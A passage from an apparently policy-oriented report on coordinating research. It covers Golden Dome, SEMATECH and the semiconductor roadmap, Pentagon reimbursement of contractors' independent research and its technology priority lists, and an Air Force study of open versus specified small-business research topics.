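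The Army did little of this testing, and it gave up the second design that it might have fallen back on. It appointed independent review teams, but programme officials told RAND that many of the reviewers had worked on the programme or still had ties to it. RAND recommends having outside critics attack a concept early and developing rival concepts alongside it. Making parts that are useful separately would also limit the damage, but would lose some of the benefits of designing them together.

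### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the current American missile defence programme, again has one architecture for many contractors, but this time the government has kept the integrator's job. Liang (2025), in *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*, reported that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, was responsible for drawing up the architecture. A senator told him at a hearing that he has "extraordinary authorities" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, told the committee that the Missile Defense Agency, part of the Pentagon, manages the integration of the whole system. Companies developing space-based interceptors compete for prizes for delivering working capability, and those building the command-and-control system belong to a coalition whose members hold one another to deadlines. Guetlein also said that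 every component can operate independently, so the government can replace one without rebuilding the rest. That should limit the damage from a bad component, but it would not help if a shared assumption were wrong, such as the expectation that interceptors will become cheap enough to keep up with an enemy's missiles. He estimated the cost at about $185 billion through 2035, whereas the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, later estimated $1.2 trillion. According to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026), Guetlein replied that the office had not costed the architecture he is building. He has not disclosed what that architecture contains, so outsiders cannot test its assumptions as the transport engineers tested the Army's.

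## SEMATECH and the semiconductor roadmap

From the late 1980s, the Pentagon paid about half the cost of SEMATECH, a computer chip research consortium, and let 14 rival chipmakers run it. This was almost the opposite of the Army's later approach to Future Combat Systems, in which the Army wrote the overall concept and paid for all the work.

Japanese firms greatly increased their share of the world chip market in the early 1980s. According to SEMATECH's final report to the Pentagon (1997), the Defense Science Board thought in 1987 that it was unacceptable for American forces to depend on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips, because those forces relied on better technology to win. The board recommended a consortium to improve American chip manufacturing, and Congress agreed to match what the companies paid.

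SEMATECH's members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. A firm that sold $20 million of chips therefore paid 5% of its sales, while one that sold $3 billion paid 0.5%. Some smaller firms said they could not afford to join, and foreign-owned firms were not allowed to. By the end of 1996 the government had paid $848 million and the members $863 million.

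SEMATECH's members planned its research. DARPA, which handled the government's money, took part in board meetings but had no vote. GAO's *Federal Research* concluded that SEMATECH had worked well because its members led it and their senior executives were actively involved, though GAO was unsure whether other industries could repeat this.

### What rivals would share

SEMATECH's members cooperated on manufacturing methods while still competing on products. SEMATECH did not design chips, and its rules prohibited it from selling any. Members could do any other research they liked. At its site in Austin, Texas, SEMATECH bought manufacturing machines, experimented with them and passed on what it learned. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from members, and several executives thought these people were the easiest way to spread the technology.

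Manufacturing was still a sensitive subject for SEMATECH's members. Two chipmakers can buy the same machines, but one may get more working chips from each silicon wafer because it uses them better, and it has little reason to tell its rivals how. The machines were easier to discuss because the members bought them from outside suppliers.

SEMATECH moved its money towards those suppliers. In 1989 it spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers, but by 1991 it was spending about $130 million of its $233 million budget on them.

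Suppose making an etching machine more reliable would cost $20 million and save each of ten chipmakers $5 million. None of them would pay for this alone. If all ten share the cost, each pays $2 million and ends up $3 million better off, without revealing much about its own factory.

A chipmaker that refused to help pay for a better machine would get it too, so each had a reason to let the others pay. SEMATECH at first tried to prevent this by forbidding suppliers to sell non-members any machine developed with its help for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy first, which could put them six to nine months ahead.

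LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that it had given up developing advanced processes in favour of cash grants to equipment companies. Grants also could not save a supplier if chipmakers kept buying elsewhere. GAO suggested that Congress make further funding depend on members building long-term relationships with their suppliers, and later reported that members thought the industry had moved towards such relationships.

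American chipmakers overtook their Japanese rivals in world market share in 1992. SEMATECH called itself a "resounding success", though it credited the recovery in chip sales mostly to its members' employees and claimed a larger role in the recovery of the equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow point to other causes: a fall in the dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition, and a shift in the market from memory chips towards microprocessors. SEMATECH probably helped the suppliers, but the market figures don't show how much.

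### The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984

Rivals that plan research together risk breaking antitrust law, a worry that AI developers now share. In the United States, a firm that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the harm it caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk for joint research. It required courts to weigh a venture's benefits against any harm to competition, instead of treating the venture as automatically illegal. It also limited damages to the actual harm for ventures that notified the government of their plans.

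Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, call this a partial exemption. Members could still lose a case, and the Act did not protect exchanges of information about prices or sales that the research did not require. The law made it safer for chipmakers to cooperate, but they still needed a reason to do so. Japanese competition and government money gave SEMATECH's members that reason.

### Less duplication or less effort

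Irwin and Klenow studied whether SEMATECH membership changed how much firms spent on research. They collected accounts from 71 American firms for as many years from 1970 to 1993 as they could get, a total of 689 yearly observations. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 original members.

After 1987 the members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, while that of the other firms rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The two groups were different to begin with, so Irwin and Klenow allowed for each firm's usual spending, its age, its spending the year before and changes that affected the whole industry. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 points, the midpoint of that range, would be about $300 million a year.

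A drop in research spending can mean that firms are duplicating less work, or that each is relying on the others to do the research. Suppose ten firms would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for $10 million, total spending falls by $90 million and every firm learns as much as before. If each firm instead cancels a $9 million project of its own because it hopes to use the others' research, spending also falls by $90 million, but the industry loses whatever those projects would have discovered.

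Irwin and Klenow thought their result fitted the first explanation better. They had also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets. Only five replied. Three reported no effect, and two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient. Productivity figures might have helped settle the matter, since firms that learn less should eventually improve more slowly, but the figures varied too much to show anything.

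Irwin and Klenow added that if SEMATECH merely saved its members money, they should have been willing to pay for it themselves. Flamm and Wang disagreed, arguing that shared research can also make new projects worthwhile. For example, if two firms split the cost of preliminary work, each may then start a project of its own that would otherwise have been too expensive.

Flamm and Wang also found serious problems in Irwin and Klenow's study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results in their main table, and 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. When Flamm and Wang added more firms and five more years of data, the estimates varied considerably between methods and had wide margins of error. They still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they did not think this showed what kind of research SEMATECH did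 or whether it deserved a subsidy.

They put more weight on the members' decision to keep paying, and to pay more than before, after federal funding ended in 1996. This is good evidence that the surviving members found SEMATECH useful, but it doesn't show that they would have started it without the government.

### A date for each generation of chips

To make chips with smaller features, a manufacturer needs new equipment and materials at the same time, including light sources, lenses, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools. If a coating is ready three years before the light source it is meant for, its supplier earns nothing from it in the meantime. The suppliers therefore needed a common timetable, known as a roadmap.

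*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how the semiconductor industry produced a shared roadmap. Spencer and Seidel both worked at SEMATECH, which had held planning workshops since 1987. In 1991 a workshop organised by a government advisory committee and the White House science office set out how American firms could reach one generation of chips early, by 2000. People in the industry thought this was possible but questioned whether it was worth the money. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, took over the work, and Gordon Moore of Intel led the committee that produced the first 15-year roadmap in 1992.

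About 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Texas. They split into 11 groups for subjects such as wiring, packaging and lithography (printing patterns onto the wafer with light), and moved between group and joint sessions until their plans were consistent. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for lithography and 20% for cleaning, so suppliers had some idea of how expensive their machines could be.

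The roadmap assumed that Moore's Law would continue, which at the time meant four times as many components on a chip every three years. Many experts doubted this, but in 1994 the organisers could not agree on a slower rate, so they kept the old one.

New editions followed in 1994 and 1997, and the roadmap became international in 1999. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS, 2001) had sponsors in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. More than 800 people contributed to it, according to Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002).

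### The entry for 2006

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) gave 2006 as the year when manufacturers would first ship chips of the "100-nanometre" generation. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and the name refers to half the distance between neighbouring lines on a memory chip. Working groups then calculated what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by that date:

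| Requirement for lithography | 1997 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in lining up one layer with another | 85 nm | 35 nm |
| Largest error in the width of a transistor's gate | 20 nm | 7 nm |
| Precision of tools that measure the width | 4 nm | 1.4 nm |
| Thickness of the light-sensitive coating | 600–1,000 nm | 300–500 nm |

Colours in the roadmap's tables showed whether each need had a solution, had one being worked on, or had none that anybody knew of. Many needs for the 100-nanometre generation had no known solution. The most advanced machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which the organisers expected to reach its limit at about that generation. No known material was transparent enough to make lenses for much shorter wavelengths. The candidates to replace 193-nanometre light included extreme ultraviolet light (which needs mirrors instead of lenses), X-rays, electron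 beams and ion beams.

A chart showed when each candidate should move from research to development and then to trial production. A coatings manufacturer could see how thin its coatings had to be and by when, and that it should not yet commit to one kind of radiation. The organisers wanted the document to be a roadmap "of technology needs, not solutions", and endorsed none of the candidates.

The entry was wrong about both the date and the light source. Manufacturers reached this generation two or three years early, using the same 193-nanometre light, which engineers kept improving for well over a decade. Extreme ultraviolet machines did not enter large-scale production until about 2019. These mistakes did little harm because nobody had to abandon the old light on a fixed date. The Army's 19-ton limit did much more damage because it was binding.

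Target dates also worked better in the semiconductor roadmap than in Strategic Computing. Chip engineers could extrapolate from decades of steady progress, whereas DARPA's researchers were guessing when computers would be able to see. The industry also corrected its dates every few years. Suppliers had a strong reason to take the roadmap seriously, because their customers had helped to write it and would want to buy products that met its targets.

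The roadmap was not binding and came with no funding. SEMATECH used it as its strategic plan, and government agencies used it to help set their funding priorities, but research on the later generations was often short of funds. *Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?* cites an estimate that in 2003 American producers were $1.5 billion short of what the roadmap's goals required.

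The organisers also avoided business decisions. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) carries a notice that the roadmap is for "technology assessment only" and ignores commercial considerations about particular products. The notice presumably helped reduce antitrust risk, since it is legally safer for rivals to agree on what a machine must do than on which supplier to buy it from.

### Leading progress or recording it

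The 1994 edition put the 180-nanometre generation in 2001, but three years later the organisers moved it to 1999. They explained that leading companies treated the published dates as targets to beat, and they took the roadmap's "fast obsolescence" as a measure of its success. If they were right, the roadmap sped up progress by showing each firm what its rivals were aiming for.

However, the dates came from extending past trends, and chips had been shrinking steadily long before 1992. The 1997 edition put the long-run rate of shrinkage at about 10.5% a year, the same as in the previous edition, but at 15.5% between 1995 and 1999. The organisers attributed the faster pace to the booming chip market. Kahng, who worked on the 2001 edition, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's unresolved tensions.

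The roadmap's effect can't be settled by comparison, because there was no second chip industry without one. Competition and growing sales would probably have kept chips shrinking anyway. The roadmap more likely helped with timing, by making it less common for one missing part to delay all the others.

The last international roadmap, dated 2015, came out in 2016, and the engineering society IEEE started a broader successor. By then smaller features no longer brought the same gains in speed and cost, and designers of phones, data centres and sensors wanted different things from their chips, so a single timetable was less useful. Only four companies still made the most advanced chips, down from more than a dozen, and these four could arrange much of their research directly with suppliers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung had each agreed to buy shares in ASML, the only firm developing extreme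 ultraviolet machines for mass production, and to help pay for its research.

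## Priority lists and the research that defence contractors choose for themselves

Equipment suppliers took the semiconductor roadmap seriously because their customers, the chipmakers, had helped to write it. The Pentagon hopes defence firms will take its lists of priority technologies seriously too, but these lists are often not the best guide to what it will buy.

### Recovering the cost

When firms choose their own research, they recover its cost as overhead spread over all their contracts.

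Suppose a firm does $900 million of work a year for the Pentagon and $100 million for other customers, and spends $20 million on its own research. If it spreads that expense evenly, it adds 2% to the cost of every contract, and $18 million of the total goes to the Pentagon's contracts. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the Pentagon pays its share. On a fixed-price contract, the firm has to include the research in its price and may lose to a rival with lower overhead. Firms therefore have a reason to limit this spending even though the Pentagon repays much of it.

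The firm and a Pentagon contracting officer agree on a provisional overhead rate, then settle the final rate after the firm reports its spending, which can take years. Officials check whether the costs qualify, but they reject little. GAO found that in a set of agreements from October 2014 to February 2020, officials questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in planned research costs and eventually removed $202 million, or 1.4%. The Pentagon's yearly reimbursements rose from $3.5 billion in 2014 to $5.3 billion in 2018, when they equalled more than a third of its science and technology budget.

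Some of this money pays for work that is not fully independent, though it is officially called that. Gansler and Lucyshyn (2015), in *Independent Research and Development (IR&D)*, describe how the rocket maker ATK Thiokol modified a motor for a Japanese customer and charged the development to overhead as its own independent research. In 2005 a federal court ruled that research counts as independent unless a contract explicitly requires it.

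### Who judges whether research is useful

Gansler and Lucyshyn argue that officials often cannot describe a technology they need until somebody has built a rough version of it. If so, officials who picked the projects would miss some of the best ones. A commercial firm can recover its research costs through the prices it charges many customers. Defence contractors have few customers besides the government, and the reimbursement also makes up for that.

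Since at least 1991, Congress has protected firms' freedom to choose their own research, but it has changed who judges whether a project is relevant. Under the 1991 law, the Pentagon could refuse to pay for research that was not of "potential interest" to it. That test was easy to pass, since the acceptable aims included making American industry more competitive and reducing pollution. A 2016 law gave the job of judging relevance to the firm's chief executive.

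The Pentagon put this into effect by changing its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023). A large contractor can now recover a project's costs only if its chief executive has determined that the project will advance needs the Pentagon has described. This formally ties repayment to the published priorities, but contracting officers no longer judge whether projects are of interest, and the Pentagon dropped a plan to make firms submit the chief executive's determination. A firm is therefore unlikely to lose money by ignoring a priority. Large contractors must still describe their projects in a Pentagon database, where 31 firms make 99% of the entries, and they can lose money if they fail to report one.

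### Spending money to win a contract

*Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* (Lichtenberg, 1986) uses signalling, an idea from labour economics, to explain why the Pentagon would encourage firms to spend their own money on research when it can also hire them to do it. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can infer it from a degree if able people find degrees easier to earn. Similarly, when the Pentagon does not know which firm could best build a new aircraft, it holds a design competition and judges the firms by the quality of their proposals.

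Proposals help officials identify capable firms only if good proposals cost those firms less than they cost weak ones, and if the firms pay at least part of the cost. Suppose a contract would bring $100 million in profit. A firm that already understands the technology could prepare a convincing design for $30 million, while another firm would have to spend $120 million. If each firm had to pay for its own design, only the first would try. If the Pentagon repaid everything, both could submit convincing designs, and officials would learn little about which firm was better.

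Lockheed spent about $75 million of its own money between 1964 and 1966 to improve its chances of winning future contracts, and had more than 1,000 employees working on the proposal for one transport aircraft. One of its vice presidents estimated that it spent the low hundreds of millions of dollars on a proposed fighter before submitting a design in 1986. Much of this work had to start before the official competition, because a firm that first heard of a project from the formal request for proposals had in effect already lost.

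Official statistics at the time counted all research that companies paid for as civilian. Lichtenberg tested this assumption with figures for 187 firms from 1979 to 1984, looking at how each firm's own research spending changed as its sales to the government and to other customers changed. An extra dollar of government sales was associated with 9.8 cents of extra research spending, compared with 2.3 cents for an extra dollar of other sales.

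In 1984 these firms sold $85.8 billion to the government and $908.3 billion to everyone else. Lichtenberg estimated that the government sales led to about $8.4 billion of company research and the other sales to about $20.9 billion. Government sales therefore accounted for almost 29% of this research, up from 20% in 1979. He concluded that about 30% of private industrial research in 1984 was related to government purchases, mostly for defence.

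The share depends heavily on the method. A simpler calculation in the same paper gave 5.2 cents of research for each dollar of government sales, which would make the share about 18%. Lichtenberg had good reason to reject it, because research can itself help a firm win government sales and his contract records measured those sales imperfectly. He relied instead on changes in the government's total demand for the kinds of product each firm sold. Scherer had earlier classified about 15,000 patents by who would use the inventions, and put the federal government's share of company-funded research at about 15%. Even at 15%, firms were paying for a good deal of government-oriented research that the official statistics missed.

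Competition seems to have mattered most. Each dollar of competitive contracts was associated with about 42 cents of company research, compared with 5 cents for other contracts, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The 42-cent estimate has a wide margin of error, and about three quarters of the competitive contracts, by value, were competitions on price rather than design. Still, this is roughly what one would expect if firms do research to win the next contract.

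Firms can also make a bid look cheaper by promising to pay for some future research themselves. The Department of Defense proposed changing its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* so that officials would treat such promises consistently when comparing bids.

Competing for contracts is expensive. Lichtenberg cites a study of 14 small research contracts in which the bidders' combined costs ranged from 3% to 150% of the contract's value. Gansler and Lucyshyn describe how ITT Defense used reimbursed research to develop a laser that protects helicopters from missiles, then lost the competition to Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. A losing firm may find another use for its work, but firms preparing for the same competition are likely to study similar things, like the two firms that both chose approach A.

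If Lichtenberg is right, a priority list that names lasers will lead firms to study them mainly when the firms also expect the Pentagon to buy lasers.

### Better Buying Power and the briefing rule

In the 1990s the Pentagon cut back its technical discussions with firms, partly to protect their independence. By 2010 it had admitted that it knew too little about the research it was paying for. Between 2010 and 2015 it announced three rounds of purchasing reforms, called Better Buying Power, which aimed in part to make firms' research more relevant to military needs.

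In 2012 the Pentagon opened a website, the Defense Innovation Marketplace, where firms could learn about its needs and report their projects. Firms were nervous about entering trade secrets on a site where they also advertised products, because officials might confuse the two or use the secrets to increase competition and lower prices.

The pressure grew in November 2014, when the Secretary of Defense, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for new ways to keep American forces ahead of their rivals. Officials called this the third offset strategy, counting the strategy of the 1970s as the second. Hagel acknowledged that the Pentagon could no longer start or control the development of new technologies as it once had. The Pentagon therefore needed firms' own research more than before, but had less influence over what they studied.

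The third round of Better Buying Power included a proposal that firms find a Pentagon sponsor before starting a project. One industry representative complained that this would take the "I" out of "IR&D" (independent research and development). Gansler and Lucyshyn also opposed it, arguing that most defence agencies concentrate on near-term needs and would favour conventional ideas. They thought the Pentagon should publish one clear technology strategy and collect fewer reports from firms. Their interviews included staff at three large defence firms, who had an obvious interest in fewer controls, but it is reasonable to expect the Pentagon to explain what it wants before it asks firms for more reports.

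The Department of Defense settled on a milder rule in November 2016, in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016). A large contractor had to discuss each new project with a knowledgeable official before spending money on it, then record the official's name and the date. The official did not have to approve the project, but a firm that skipped the discussion could not recover the cost.

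Three of the nine respondents to the draft rule welcomed the aim of better communication. Others predicted that firms would drift towards projects liked by particular officials, who might not share the Pentagon's long-term priorities. Several said the rule would bring back technical reviews that Congress had rejected. The Department of Defense answered that the discussions would be informal and would add little work. It also dropped a requirement that firms submit an annual summary of results.

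Firms also asked what would happen if no official was willing to meet them, and the Pentagon told them to contact its research office. Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Requires Technical Interchange for IR&D Cost Allowability* (2016) pointed out that the rule did not settle whether a firm could still recover its costs if the Pentagon failed to take part. This was a serious weakness, especially for new ideas, since there may be no official who knows about a technology that nobody has developed yet. One conversation per project is a small thing to ask in return for billions of dollars a year, but the Pentagon made payment depend on whether its staff were available.

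The rule did not last long enough for anyone to learn who was right. In September 2017 the Pentagon told contracting officers to stop enforcing it, according to the accounting firm PBMares. It formally removed the rule in August 2018, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *DoD Rescinds IR&D "Technical Interchange" Requirement* (2018).

### The projects that firms finished in 2018

In a 2020 audit, GAO compared the database entries for all 2,242 projects that firms completed in fiscal year 2018 with ten priorities that the Pentagon had derived from its January 2018 defence strategy. The priorities included AI, cyber, space, microelectronics and hypersonic weapons. GAO found that 38% of the projects matched a priority, and concluded that industry had "responded" to the priorities by investing almost 40% of its research funding in related technologies.

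That conclusion does not follow from the data. The 38% is a share of projects, and GAO left out the cost figures because they were unreliable. If 38 projects out of 100 match a priority and cost $1 million each, while the other 62 cost $5 million each, the matching projects receive 11% of the money. If the matching projects cost $5 million each and the others cost $1 million, the matching projects receive 75%.

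A bigger problem is that firms had probably begun many of the projects they finished in 2018 before the priorities existed, since industry had told the Pentagon during the dispute over briefings that many projects last several years. GAO gave no figure for an earlier year, so we cannot tell whether the share had risen. Several of the priorities are also so broad that a satellite maker or a chip designer could match one by carrying on as usual. To show that the list influenced the firms' research, GAO would have needed to know what they would have done without it. The US Air Force's experience with specified and open research topics comes closer to such a comparison.

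The other 62% of projects are equally poor evidence that firms ignored the Pentagon. The database summaries left out classified work. The Army also had priorities that were not among the ten, such as long-range missiles and new combat vehicles, and one firm told GAO that it had to invest in these to win Army contracts. Firms also studied the Pentagon's budget requests, and some had built software to compare its spending plans with their own research. This fits Lichtenberg's account, since a budget is better evidence of what the Pentagon intends to buy than a priority list is.

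GAO also examined a random sample of 444 projects that firms had completed between 2014 and 2018. It classed 67% as incremental, meaning low-risk work for products that would soon be in use, and 14% as disruptive, meaning riskier work that might lead to a breakthrough. It could not classify the other 19%. Disruptive projects made up 17% of those it could classify. Innovative commercial companies had earlier told GAO that they put about 20% of their research money into disruptive work, so defence firms don't look much more cautious, though this again compares a share of projects with a share of spending.

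Firms explained that they had to meet the Pentagon's existing needs to stay profitable, while priorities such as quantum science would take years to produce anything they could sell. Lockheed Martin, for example, said in 2005 that about 60% of its internal research budget went to work it expected to affect a programme within 12 months.

The Pentagon would have struggled to notice any of this. Its database listed an estimated cost of $1 for many of the completed projects, and firms did not have to enter the final cost. Some firms kept their descriptions vague to protect secrets. In 2019 the Air Force made 56% of the searches in the database and the Navy less than 1%. GAO found no sign that firms' projects had been considered in four recent defence research strategies, and officials confirmed that they did not use the data for planning.

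In 2014, the Pentagon dropped the requirement in its instructions that planners consider this research. But around the same time, a new reporting rule raised the number of entries from under 1,000 a year to between 5,000 and 7,000. Planners who did not use these entries could easily pay for research that firms were already doing, or miss a gap that no firm was filling.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations. In June 2021 it endorsed new database fields for a project's cost, type and link to official priorities. It also promised to require a yearly review of firms' research, with a new instruction due by June 2022. In July 2023 the instruction was still unfinished, according to GAO.

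### From fourteen areas to six

Meanwhile, the priorities kept changing. The Pentagon added 5G wireless to the original ten in August 2019. In February 2022 it issued a list of fourteen "critical technology areas", which it cut to six in November 2025. A firm that started a long renewable energy project because of the list of fourteen could have had nothing to sell by the time the field stopped being a priority.

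The latest cut was less drastic than it looks from the numbers alone. McKenzie reports that the Pentagon combined its work on wireless, sensing and quantum technology under one of the new headings. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI heading could be read to include microelectronics, software and networks. Michael also said subjects missing from the list would still receive money.

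In his May 2026 testimony, Michael complained that the longer list had confused industry, but he gave no evidence. The ten contractors GAO interviewed for its 2020 audit described the earlier list as a high-level guide that helped shape their research plans. Still, Michael is probably right that fourteen priorities were too many. If a list includes most of modern technology, a firm can describe almost anything it already does as a priority, and the list gives it no reason to drop one project for another.

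The officials in charge of the six areas run "technology sprints", which are supposed to produce something usable within months. According to McKenzie, Michael intends to leave longer-term innovation to DARPA and basic research to universities. That could leave a gap in longer-term research, because firms already favour short-term projects and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut Pentagon research spending by about a third.

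Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* suggests that technology companies might offset part of the cut. Companies that sell to both civilian and military customers spend more of their own money on research than traditional defence contractors do. But they have less reason to study problems that only armed forces have, so they are unlikely to replace all the lost research.

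### Roadmaps without budgets

Firms sell mostly to the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Michael's research office does not control what those services spend. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (February 2026) examined how well the office could influence the services.

Each of the fourteen areas had a roadmap, but the office had not issued guidance on what a roadmap should contain or whom its writers should consult. Only three roadmaps covered the workforce in detail, five covered the state of the industry, and eight covered laboratories and other infrastructure. The quantum science roadmap described possible applications in detail, while the one for human-machine interfaces offered a basic introduction. The office had also not told the services how much to invest in each area, whereas the semiconductor roadmap had given suppliers numerical targets.

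The office has little power to correct a service that follows its own priorities. Its officials told GAO that they see only the main totals of the services' research budgets and usually have less than two weeks to review them. They could not make the services combine overlapping work on alternative navigation systems, even though members of Congress also wanted this. They said they had to rely on persuasion in such cases.

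Offering money did not solve the problem either. In 2021 the office created a fund for experiments that would help the services fight together. Army officials first thought it was "free money", then learned that the Pentagon would cut their other research to pay for it. Navy officials complained that the office chose projects that did not match the Navy's priorities. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed cancelling the fund.

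GAO recommended that the office issue guidance for the roadmaps and tell the services each year how much investment each area needs, and the Pentagon agreed. If the Pentagon also shared those amounts with firms, they would learn much more than they can from six headings.

GAO also suggested that Congress let the office certify the services' research budgets, as other Pentagon offices do for testing and cyber. The services would submit their plans early, and Congress would receive a report on any that the office judged inadequate. All three services objected that this would cause delays, add work and restrict their autonomy.

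The case against giving the research office more power has some merit. The services are closer to the people who will use the equipment, and the office has changed its priorities three times since 2018. Air Force officials also said that the office already received more data than it could analyse. Giving it more power would bring budgets into line with its priority list, which is an improvement only if the list is right. But under the present arrangement, firms may face two conflicting sets of priorities, and a firm that wants to sell something will sensibly follow the set that is funded.

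Since GAO studied the system of fourteen areas, Michael has brought more of the Pentagon's research organisations under his control. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there was now an effort to give the officials in charge of the areas some budget authority. Michael had not announced such an effort when he cut the list. The former official said that most of their predecessors in the first Trump administration had roadmaps but no budgets, and that some of the people who did control budgets refused to follow the roadmaps.

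## A test of specified against open research topics in the US Air Force

GAO could not tell whether the Pentagon's priorities had changed what firms studied, because it had nothing to compare their choices with. The US Air Force's research awards for small firms allow a comparison. From 2018 the Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side, inviting proposals for a named technology in one and for anything it might need in the other. In *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2025), Howell, Rathje and colleagues used the scores of winners and losers to estimate the effect of each kind of award.

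### Silver paint and "unknown unknowns"

Both competitions belonged to Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that Congress created in 1982. A firm first applies for a small award to show that an idea is feasible. It can then apply for a larger one, usually $300,000 to $2 million at the Air Force, to build a prototype. The armed forces can use the result only by signing a later contract outside the programme. The study focuses on the first award.

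Some firms never seek such a contract and live on a series of small awards. Critics call them "SBIR mills", after the programme's initials. In the 2010s, only 20% to 25% of the Pentagon's first-stage money went to firms that had received none in the previous three years.

Most of the specified topics came from the Air Force's research laboratory. One was for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft, and another was for large lithium-ion batteries that would be safe in nuclear missiles. In the open topic, first used in May 2018, the Air Force gave no direction about the technology and invited "unknown unknowns". The topic was meant for firms already developing something for civilian customers that the Air Force might also use. One round in 2019 had 61 specified topics and one open topic.

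An open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, while a specified award paid about $150,000 for nine. A specified topic attracted 14 proposals on average and had two or three winners, compared with 275 proposals and 147 winners for an open topic. The Air Force judged both kinds of proposal by the same procedure, sometimes with the same evaluators.

### Just above and just below the line

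Three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force then funded the proposals with the highest total scores in each topic until the money ran out. Howell and colleagues concentrated on firms close to the cutoff, because the winners as a whole were probably better firms than the losers and might have done well without an award.

When a topic has money for 100 awards, the firms ranked 100th and 101st are almost equally good, but only the 100th gets one. If, across many topics, firms just above the cutoff later win more contracts than firms just below it, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

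The method would fail if evaluators could lift firms they favoured above the funding cutoff. That would have been difficult, because no evaluator controlled the total score and the cutoff depended on the budget. There was also no suspicious cluster of firms just above the cutoff, and firms on either side were similar in age, size and earlier patents.

The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Of these, 1,056 entered one of six open topics and 1,227 entered one of 328 specified topics. The main estimates use firms at every rank but give more weight to those near the award cutoff. Using only the two nearest ranks on each side gives similar results.

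### Contracts, investors and patents

The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chance of each outcome by January 2023, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Open award | Specified award | Share of all firms in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 | −8.6 (could be zero) | 16.6% |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | −0.6 (could be zero) | 9.2% |
| Patent | +8.9 | −8.7 (weak evidence) | 11.2% |
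| More than one further award from the programme | −0.7 (could be zero) | +9.3 (weak evidence) | 3.1% |

Open awards helped firms to sell to the military, attract investors and obtain patents. Specified awards had no positive effect on any of these, but they did raise a firm's chance of winning more awards from the same programme. The evidence for this increase is weak in the main sample and stronger in 14,743 proposals from 2003 to 2016, where the increase was 5.7 percentage points. Specified awards also failed to increase contracts, investment or patents in those years, before the open competition began, so they did not lack these benefits just because the open competition had attracted the best projects.

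These figures compare winners with losers in the same kind of competition, so they don't measure how often firms in specified topics sold to the military. Those firms were more likely than open applicants to have had a military contract before they applied (15.8% against 11.3%), but winning a specified award doesn't seem to have improved their chances of getting one afterwards.

The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. The two kinds of award differed by 20 points in their effect on military contracts, but the plausible range is from about 1 point to 39. When the team used all 21,365 proposals since 2003, the difference shrank to 9.4 points. An earlier version of the study by Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of an open award at 9.8 points on military contracts and only 6 on venture capital.

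Jason Rathje, one of the four researchers, worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. The Air Force stood to benefit if the study found that its reform worked. But the team could hardly have done the study without inside access, because the Air Force never publishes the scores or the names of unsuccessful applicants.

### Different topics or different applicants

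The open competition attracted different firms from the specified topics. Almost 10% of its applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% for the specified topics, and more of them were in places like Silicon Valley. Such firms might benefit more from any award, which would make the open competition look better even if the wording of the topic made no difference. Howell and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

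Adjusting for each firm's age and number of employees and for 25 narrow classes of technology reduced the difference in the effect on military contracts only from 20 points to 18.6. Splitting the sample by age and size showed that the difference in contracts came mainly from the older and larger firms. The difference in venture capital, however, came almost entirely from the younger firms.

The next check covered only specified topics, some of which were much less specific than others. To gauge how specific each topic was, the team used software to measure how much its proposals differed, assuming that less specific topics attract more varied ideas. One of the least specific topics was a wearable device to detect chemical hazards, and one of the most specific was a modification to a model of metal fatigue in landing gear.

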